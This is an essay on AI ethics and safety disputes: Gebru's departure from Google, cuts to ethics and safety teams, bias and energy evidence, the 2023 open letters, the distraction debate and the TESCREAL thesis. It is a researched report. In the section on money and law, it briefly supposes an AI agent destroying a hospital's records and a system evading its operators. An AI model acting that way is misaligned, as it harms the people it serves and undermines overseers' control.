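"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes harms that arise when readers put too much trust in fluent text. When researchers asked GPT-3 about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, it wrote a fluent biography of the group's leader that included a seat in parliament he never held. Extremists could use such text to fill a message board with imaginary supporters and make a recruit feel less alone. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". In the first two cases nobody is accountable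 for whether the text is true, and in the third the fluent translation hid the man's meaning.

### The dispute, November 2020 to February 2021

Gebru had told her superiors about the paper early. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, wrote to her that he "would definitely learn from reading it", according to Simonite (2021) in the Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Gebru asked more than 30 researchers for comments and told the public-relations and policy staff what she was planning. The authors then submitted the paper to FAccT.

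On 19 November, a week before Thanksgiving, vice-president Megan Kacholia called Gebru to a meeting at short notice and gave her until 27 November to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Kacholia let Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her the written objections to the paper but told him not to send them. According to Gebru's notes, the objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and they included no requests for specific changes. Gebru replied with six pages of answers and asked how she could revise the paper. On 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn it or removed the names.

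Gebru sent two emails on 1 December. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and created a more open process for later work. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to prepare her team. In the other, sent to an internal list for women in Google's main AI laboratory, she advised them to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody in charge was accountable for the results, and to look for ways to put pressure on the company from outside.

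Kacholia answered on 2 December that Google could not agree to the conditions. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the message to the women's list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru was on a road trip and first heard from a member of her team that she had "resigned".

Google maintains that she resigned. Dean wrote to staff the next day that Gebru had threatened to leave unless the company met her demands, and that "We accept and respect her decision to resign". In the same email, which appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, he objected that the paper was shared one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias.

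Gebru says Google fired her. In an interview with MIT Technology Review on 14 December, she said that senior people she could not identify had used a process she had never seen to stop a paper that cited 128 works. She did not think the paper was the only reason she was fired. She had been in conflict with managers over the treatment of women and Black employees for most of her two years at the company.

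The accounts disagree more about what to call the events than about what happened. Gebru offered to leave, but on a later date and only if Google refused her terms. DatacenterDynamics reports her saying that she would have resigned after an appropriate amount of time. Google chose the date, cut off her email account at once and cited her conduct, which it did not need to do if it was simply accepting a resignation. This looks much more like a dismissal than a resignation, although her offer gave the company an opening. Nobody has published her email to Kacholia, so the evidence is incomplete.

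Dean's objections also do not explain why Google ordered the paper withdrawn. Authors routinely add missing citations before publication, and FAccT's reviewers had accepted the paper. Simonite could not establish who wanted it stopped. Some employees pointed to Google's search and advertising businesses, where language models had commercial value. Others suspected rival ethics teams with closer ties to the product groups.

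Mitchell believed that sexism and racism had played a part. She used an automated script to search her work email for notes on incidents of discrimination. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and copied confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equity.

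The paper listed four authors when it came out in March 2021. In a later lecture, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited seven people, including three Google employees missing from the published list. The paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Gebru had titled her six-page reply to Kacholia "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google".

### Protest and the founding of DAIR

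By 15 December 2020 more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called Gebru's dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". In the week of her departure, Fortune (2020) reported, the US labour board accused Google in a separate case of using dismissals and intimidation to suppress staff activism. Two directors, David Baker and Samy Bengio, later left, and Baker said publicly that he did so because of Google's treatment of Gebru. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive. FAccT's organisers ended the company's sponsorship of the conference, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 Google grant.

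Dean apologised for not having handled the matter "with more sensitivity". Google began to count progress on diversity in its senior executives' performance reviews and put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Gebru had asked for a process in which researchers could see who was judging their work. Google instead required more input from lawyers and product teams on future projects about sensitive or commercial topics. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of language models, complained that company lawyers had played down the problems described in another paper and removed references to Google's technology.

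Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after she left Google. Foundations paid for it; she had told Simonite that researchers needed an alternative to money from Google or the US Defense Department. Alex Hanna, a sociologist from the Ethical AI team, soon joined her. DAIR supports projects including the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which people who label data and moderate content for AI companies research their own working conditions. Hanna and Bender also present the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The notes to its episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) refer to "AI safety" grifters, so relations with the AI safety community have not improved much on Hanna and Bender's side.

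### Cuts to ethics teams and departures from safety teams

Other companies cut their ethics teams over the next three years, usually as part of larger layoffs or reorganisations. Twitter dismissed almost all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft had about 30 people in its ethics and society team in 2020, shrank it to seven in 2022 and closed it in March 2023, but kept a separate office that set its rules on responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to generative AI.

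Safety teams ran into similar trouble from 2024. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that he had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. A month earlier OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the same team, for leaking. He said the "leak" was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that a memo he had written criticising the company's security was a major reason for his dismissal. As in Mitchell's case, the company cited the handling of documents and the researcher blamed earlier criticism.

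Safety researchers had better prospects in industry after leaving than ethics researchers did. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks and Sutskever founded a company. Alignment specialists usually know how to train leading models, so rival laboratories compete to hire them. Sociologists who can explain why a company shouldn't build a product get fewer offers from industry. Gebru did have offers but no longer wanted them. Safety researchers could therefore threaten to leave for a competitor, while ethics researchers more often had to make their case from universities and charities.

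People in both groups have called for protection for workers who speak out. Gebru called for laws to protect whistleblowers in December 2020. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks without retaliation.

### Costs and data in 2026

Dean was right that the paper's most striking emissions figure was too high. In April 2021 a Google team that included him recalculated the emissions from the training procedure as about 3 tonnes instead of 284. The researchers who made the original estimate had lacked details of how Google ran the procedure. The Google team also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted about 550 tonnes.

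Total electricity use has kept growing despite greater efficiency. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expects about 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for most of the increase. Bender and colleagues had warned that answering users' requests could eventually use far more energy than training, and the growth comes from both. The paper's question about who bears the burden has also become a local political issue in the United States, where many communities oppose new data centres. Gebru now goes further than the paper. In the interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she says the data centres are not really necessary.

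The evidence on bias supports part of Dean's case as well as the paper's. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three language models match CVs to job descriptions and changed only the names on the CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the tests and names associated with women in 11 per cent. Bender and colleagues thought this kind of hidden use especially harmful, because neither the employer nor the applicant sees the bias. But in 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested the chatbot Claude 2 on 70 kinds of decision about invented people and found that it favoured women and non-white people. Changing the instructions greatly reduced the difference. Developers can evidently shift a model's biases, sometimes too far, at least for the groups they think of testing. Bender and colleagues had argued that an auditor must already know which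 groups matter in a given country.

The paper's argument for documenting training data has held up best. In 2023 Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a list of over five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. They could do so because LAION had made the list public. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, from the same year, gave no details of the training data, so outsiders could not make the same check. No leading developer has adopted the paper's rule of collecting only what it can document, and a company that did would have had far less text than its competitors.

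### Meaning, reasoning and the mathematical proofs

The paper's claim that large language models were a distraction from better research has held up worst. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45 per cent came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a fluent but mistaken argument fails. The model also could not have relied on accidental cues in the questions, because nobody had the answers.

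These results refute the popular slogan that language models only repeat their training data and cannot reason. Bender has sometimes come close to saying this. Before they appeared, she told TIME that only magic would let a machine-learning system learn anything its training data did not contain, which is hard to reconcile with new proofs.

The paper's critics have a good objection to its claim about meaning, which denies that a model's text rests on "any model of the world". In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model had learned something about what the moves described, although Othello is much simpler than the real world and the list of moves fully determines the state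 of the board.

The second objection comes from the blogger segyges, who points out that the paper's definition covers only systems trained to predict text. Developers now also train models by trial and error, for example by rewarding a model when a Java program it writes runs correctly. The reward depends on what the program does, so by Bender and Koller's own standard the model has some access to the meaning of Java. Defenders can keep the original definition, which no longer covers leading models, or extend it, which requires a new argument because the old one depended on models having access only to form.

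Bender now replies that meaning was never in the text. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), she describes someone who wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person says yes, but denies having advised taking the umbrella. Dictionary and grammar can't settle what the "yes" committed the speaker to, so the two people have to work it out between them. On this view, a model that writes a correct sentence, or a correct proof, still isn't taking part in a conversation. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, which summarises a June 2026 interview with her, she also says that the phrase "stochastic parrots" was not an insult and applied only to models that generate text. Salvaggio's *🎯🦜* (2026), a close reading of the passage, calls the analogy "increasingly contested".

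Some mathematicians make a similar distinction. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a message to a mailing list for logicians and computer scientists, Shulman (2026) told a colleague who had praised the models' skill at finding proofs that this skill was "entirely unrelated" to whether they understand what they produce. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that hundreds of manuscripts at once will exhaust readers' attention. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, accepts that machines now solve long-open problems but regards human understanding as the real product of mathematics.

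All of these positions are consistent with the proofs, but they concede a great deal. If a model can settle open questions without understanding them, an employer or a government can infer very little about what it can do from its lack of understanding. The point about readers still holds. A patient who asks a chatbot about her pills may still suppose that someone has considered her case and will take responsibility for the advice. A mathematician doesn't need that trust, because the proof checker verifies the proofs, and OpenAI had a reputation to protect when it found a sign error in three of the manuscripts and withdrew them the next day. One can also accept that the models reason without approving of the companies. In the letter *Mathematics and the LLM*, Gualtieri (2026) calls the models an "increasingly adept mechanical assistant for reasoning, proof, and verification" and accuses the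 leading American laboratories of preying on the institutions that made them possible.

The claim that language models mean nothing by what they write does not show that advanced AI is safe. Gebru told Duran in November 2026 that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that fear of them helps billionaires keep control of the technology. She may be right about the billionaires, but the indifferent system that Yudkowsky and colleagues feared in 2010 would only have to plan and act effectively to be dangerous, whether or not it meant anything by what it wrote.

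## The open letters of 2023 and the distraction argument

Gebru's charge that fear of AI serves the people who build it became the subject of a public dispute in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. Over the next eleven weeks, safety researchers and their allies issued two open statements about the danger of such systems. People in AI ethics answered both with the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention, money or legislation away from the harm AI already does. Crawford and Calo had made a similar argument in 2016 to a much smaller audience.

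### The pause letter and the reply to it

The first statement was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and published about a week later. The institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one that outsiders could verify. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write common safety rules, and outside auditors would check that everyone followed them.

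The letter combined the concerns of both communities. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs, and whether they should build nonhuman minds that might replace them. It called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks to identify synthetic material, auditing and certification, and public money for technical safety research. To support its claim that AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity", it cited twelve works in an alphabetical list that began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

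Yoshua Bengio signed the letter on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Communications of the ACM also listed Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as signatories, and noted that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed. The letter now has 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

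Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, the four people credited on the parrots paper, replied on Friday 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and noted that they had proposed some of them, including watermarking, in 2021, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the passage at length. The four attributed the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. They also called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation, a criticism that Gebru and Torres later extended under the acronym TESCREAL.

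The two sides therefore agreed on several policies but disagreed about what was out of control. The signatories feared machines that nobody, not even their makers, could understand or control. The four authors thought that companies were making ordinary commercial decisions for which a government could hold them responsible immediately, and that talk of uncontrollable minds hid this.

Mitchell raised a more practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said nobody knew what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", so nobody could have checked whether a laboratory was keeping to the pause. She also thought the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters, including the Musk Foundation, a major donor. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

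### Hinton and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. When a CNN interviewer asked him about Gebru and others who had raised concerns at Google before him, Hinton replied that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

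In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a related topic and wrote about accidents without ranking the two. Hinton ranked extinction above discrimination when he was asked about people who had lost their jobs at Google, which he had just left by choice. One can agree with him that extinction would be worse and still think he didn't answer the question, which was whether he should have supported colleagues who complained about harm that was already happening.

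Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, answered Hinton two weeks later by urging readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, reported that Gebru found talk of autonomous AI extremely distracting.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the second statement, a single sentence in which the signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals among them, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman had not signed the pause letter, which would have required his company to stop work, whereas the new statement required no action from anyone.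 That fits the suspicion that executives preferred the warning to the remedy, although a single sentence can also bring together people who agree about a danger but not about what to do.

The next day, the website fast.ai published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). The writers asked whether the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the executives should close their data centres and hand everything over to governments. The writers also objected to the comparisons. War in Ukraine had made nuclear conflict an immediate threat, and climate change, which the sentence omitted, had very probably begun.

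Whether an executive keeps building AI that he calls dangerous is a good test of his sincerity, but he could keep building it and still believe his own warnings. He may think that advanced AI could kill everyone, that competitors will build it anyway, and that the world is safer if his own company gets there first. Critics are right to distrust this reasoning because it is convenient for him.

### The replies in Nature and Scientific American

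In June 2023, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* joined the criticism. It argued that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this picture lets a group of executives and technologists with similar backgrounds dominate the discussion. It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

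A scholarly reply, *Big bang, low bar*, uses reasoning similar to Bostrom's expected-value argument, in which a worse outcome deserves attention even at a lower probability. The editors had called talk of doomsday harmful without estimating how likely doomsday was. This objection does not affect their second argument, because the people at greatest risk from a technology have a claim to be heard whatever the size of the risk.

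Alex Hanna and Emily Bender gave the fullest version of the ethics case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published by Scientific American online in August 2023 and in print the following February. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They also described people who label disturbing material for low pay, and employers who lay off staff and then rehire them for less to correct a machine's output. AI executives met President Biden that summer and made voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender called "toothless".

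Hanna and Bender also thought that poor research was feeding the fear. Their examples included a 155-page Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data. Outsiders could not check that claim because OpenAI had not disclosed the data. The complaint about poor research was fair in 2023. But Hanna and Bender also denied that language models could reason at all. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have refuted that, though Hanna and Bender's list of harms does not depend on it.

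### What the survey experiments found

The word "distraction" covers three claims. The first is that people who hear warnings about extinction care less about present harms. A researcher could test this by comparing people who have read such warnings with people who have not. The second is that talk of extinction leads funders and legislators to neglect present harms. Testing this would require budgets, grant records and the histories of bills, plus some estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The third is that companies encourage talk of extinction because they profit from it. The best evidence on this claim would be internal documents and lobbying records.

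Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test of the claim about attention. Their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 3,000 participants, half from Britain and half from the United States, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

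Each experiment divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. The first experiment asked participants only whether AI could cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed up capability, likelihood and impact, so the second and third experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

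Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally. Headlines about existential risk made people think a catastrophe was more possible, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second increase was statistically uncertain.

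One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of those tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points on the same scale, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Together, the three experiments give little support for a distraction effect.

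People on the safety side welcomed the finding. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the distraction claim "simply" untrue and cites Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" as a sign that any bias she had was against the safety side. Hoes was more careful. The University of Zurich quotes her as concluding that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

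Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured what people think after reading five headlines once. Months of coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas newspaper editors have limited space on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines, so their experiments cannot show whether stories about extinction displace stories about wrongful arrests in the news. Google searches for leading ethics advocates, among them Gebru, Bender and Buolamwini, were at least as common during and after the spring of 2023 as before it. This is weak evidence against the distraction argument, since interest in AI was growing generally.

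### Money and law

In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". This is a claim about institutions, and experiments on individuals can provide little evidence about it. Suppose every member of a parliamentary committee took part in Hoes and Gilardi's study and remained as worried about biased hiring software as before. The committee might still have time for only one AI bill before the next election, and choose one on catastrophic risk because famous scientists had offered to testify. A bill on hiring software would then be dropped, though no member cared less about the problem. A foundation with a fixed budget can make the same choice without any of its trustees changing their minds.

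The record for 2023 is mixed. In October President Biden signed an executive order that dealt with bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept making large grants to AI ethics organisations. But at the Bletchley summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. It supports the shift, arguing that resources are limited and other risks are more urgent. If talk of extinction had been holding back laws on present harms, those laws should have advanced after Paris. But governments were also turning towards investment in AI, so it would be hard to tell which change caused what followed.

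Safety researchers reply that many proposals address both present and future harms. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers with an interest in AI safety, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, jointly asked the US government for three policies to address current and future harms. Some members of the ethics community took a similar position. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, wrote that both present harms and uncertain future ones "warrant urgent attention" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*). Gebru and researchers at Google DeepMind signed the statement on AI harms that she was promoting.

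The reply holds for some of the measures in the pause letter and fails for others. Liability for harm caused by AI would help both a man arrested after a false face match and a hospital whose records an AI agent destroyed. If outside auditors had a right to inspect AI systems, one team could compare error rates by race and another could test whether a system evades its operators. But a register of very large computing clusters would miss COMPAS, which needs almost no computing power. A six-month halt to training would not have helped Robert Williams in Detroit either, because the software that misidentified him was already in use.

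Even when both communities support the same law, they still disagree about how to enforce it. If a regulator has 100 inspectors, each one who tests a new model for dangerous abilities is unavailable to check hiring software. Whether this is a distraction depends on how large the two dangers are. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of causing human extinction will consider 50 inspectors too few for testing models, while someone who thinks that danger is imaginary will object to assigning any.

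### What companies gain from the warnings

Critics mention two ways in which companies might benefit from frightening people about their products. One is advertising, because warning that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The other is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that the public is now too worried for companies to oppose every rule, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

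Safety researchers answer that calling a product lethal is a strange way to sell it and invites governments to ban it. They can also point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have talked about extinction, while those of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly dismissed or played down the danger. If fear sold AI, one would expect the largest sellers to use it. This is good evidence against an industry-wide plan to sell AI through fear, but weaker evidence about the specialised laboratories, which for years had more need than Microsoft or Apple to persuade investors that their future products would be extraordinary.

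The warnings are also older than the companies. Good raised the problem of control in 1965, and Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote about indifferent superintelligence in 2010, five years before OpenAI existed. Ball's claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction is therefore wrong as history, though companies certainly gave the idea a much larger audience.

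Kak's explanation is more plausible than a hoax because it does not require anyone to be insincere. An executive can fear his own technology and also prefer rules that his company can easily meet. Evidence about what he believes would therefore not show whose interests the rules serve, and regulators would still have to read each proposal closely. Profiting from fear of a danger also does not show that the danger is unreal, since smoke alarm makers profit from fear of fire.

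### The dispute in autumn 2026

The argument returned to the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humans might not exist in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) replied that a constant focus on such "fantasies" had made the real harms of AI worse. Marcus had signed the pause letter, so he was not objecting to all concern about advanced AI. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his account as a sign of what people inside the two companies think. That account counts against the marketing theory, because Coxon described fears that colleagues shared at work.

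Four days later, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich. Weapons are an awkward example for her case because Russell and the Future of Life Institute had included autonomous weapons in their research priorities a decade earlier.

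On 29 September President Trump and technology executives, including Musk, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, signed voluntary safety standards at the White House (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Gebru had just won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize, and gave interviews that autumn to WIRED, the news programme Democracy Now! and Duran. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast on 1 October, she accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She said they were lobbying for "self-policing" so that courts would not hold them liable under existing law, and described what was happening as "regulatory capture".

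The White House ceremony supports part of her case, because a company can break a voluntary standard without breaking the law. Her description of the systems as unreliable is not reassuring, because many safety researchers fear capable systems that fail unpredictably.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, also makes Gebru's charge of regulatory capture. A reporter told PBS in September that he uses the term for Anthropic's warnings. Sacks wants lighter regulation, whereas Gebru wants courts and agencies to apply the laws they already have. A politician who accepts the charge could therefore conclude either that AI companies need stricter outside control or that they need hardly any.

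Safety campaigners have moved towards demands that leading AI companies would struggle to turn to their advantage. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed. Under such a ban, a company that hoped to profit from building superintelligence would lose its main project. Gebru's proposed remedy, legal liability, is less drastic and would take effect sooner. The institute had included liability in the pause letter that she and her co-authors rejected in 2023.

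## The histories each side tells about the other

In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation, which was a claim about where its warnings came from. Gebru and Torres, a former longtermist, built a history on that claim. Their paper, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, traces the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, back to the eugenics movement. Some safety writers tell equally unflattering histories of AI ethics. Many of the claims on both sides are specific enough to check.

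### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they treat as one overlapping bundle:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, which formed around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism looks forward to the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and wants to help bring it about.
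- Cosmism, in the modern version of the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, expects people to merge with machines and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky's site LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism tries to do the most good with the money and time available.
- Longtermism makes influencing the far future a key moral priority.

In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, Torres explains that the acronym TESCREAL began as shorthand because lists of people's affiliations kept interrupting the draft. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, knew Goertzel well and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

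Torres's history starts with the early eugenicists, who wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and everyone else to have fewer. Some of them imagined going beyond perfecting human beings to create a superior species that would replace us. According to RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley, an outspoken eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Genetic engineering then offered a way to alter individuals directly instead of changing a population over generations, and a new transhumanist movement adopted the idea in the late 1980s. Its members generally want people to choose their own enhancements, a position known as liberal eugenics, though Torres thinks it would restrict freedom in practice. Torres and Gebru regard AGI as the latest means to the same end, since a machine far cleverer than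 people might cure ageing and carry digital minds into space.

Much of this history is accurate. Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and Bostrom's own history of transhumanism counts him among its forerunners. Bostrom's first paper on existential risk, in 2002, counted it as a catastrophe if humanity survived but never became "posthuman", so the concept did begin as a transhumanist one. The links to today's companies are also real. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, whose 2007 book helped spread it. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

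Gebru and Torres go further. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, as summarised by Gebru's institute, DAIR, claims that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and result in systems that harm marginalised groups. Torres points out that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to an Extropian mailing list in which he used a racial slur and said that Black people were less intelligent than white people. These examples show what some prominent people believed or wrote, but not how common such views are among the thousands of engineers who build AI, which a survey would test much better.

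The claim about harm is harder to defend, because COMPAS and the face software that failed on darker-skinned women did not come out of a race to build AGI. Old arrest records and unrepresentative photographs were enough to bias their results, without any eugenic ideas on their makers' part. Language models also pick up prejudice from ordinary web pages, as Gebru and her co-authors had explained in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Ideology may help explain why companies want ever larger models, but Gebru's earlier research better explains why the models discriminate.

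### What the critics say, and how Gebru and Torres reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the label has some use. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying it causes deaths. Both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan likens this to the common ground a medieval peasant would notice between Republicans and Democrats, who agree about elections and free speech. People outside Silicon Valley may need someone to point out the assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share.

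But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these views as if they held all seven. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other planets. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has made the same complaint more sarcastically: "I've never in my life met a cosmist." Some people who spread the thesis accept a version of this point. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* presents the bundle to a general audience, but Globaia writes in the notes to its data that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideas. It therefore limits its claim to the ideologies that drive the race.

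Gebru herself said in 2023 that Hinton and Bengio, who developed much of the technology behind current AI, "hadn't been in this bundle", and she called what followed a merger between their field and companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Torres remembers longtermists struggling for years to interest the two men in superintelligence. Gebru suspects that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Hinton says he changed his own mind because the abilities of recent language models, especially GPT-4, surprised him, which would mean that Huxley's ideas had little influence on his warnings.

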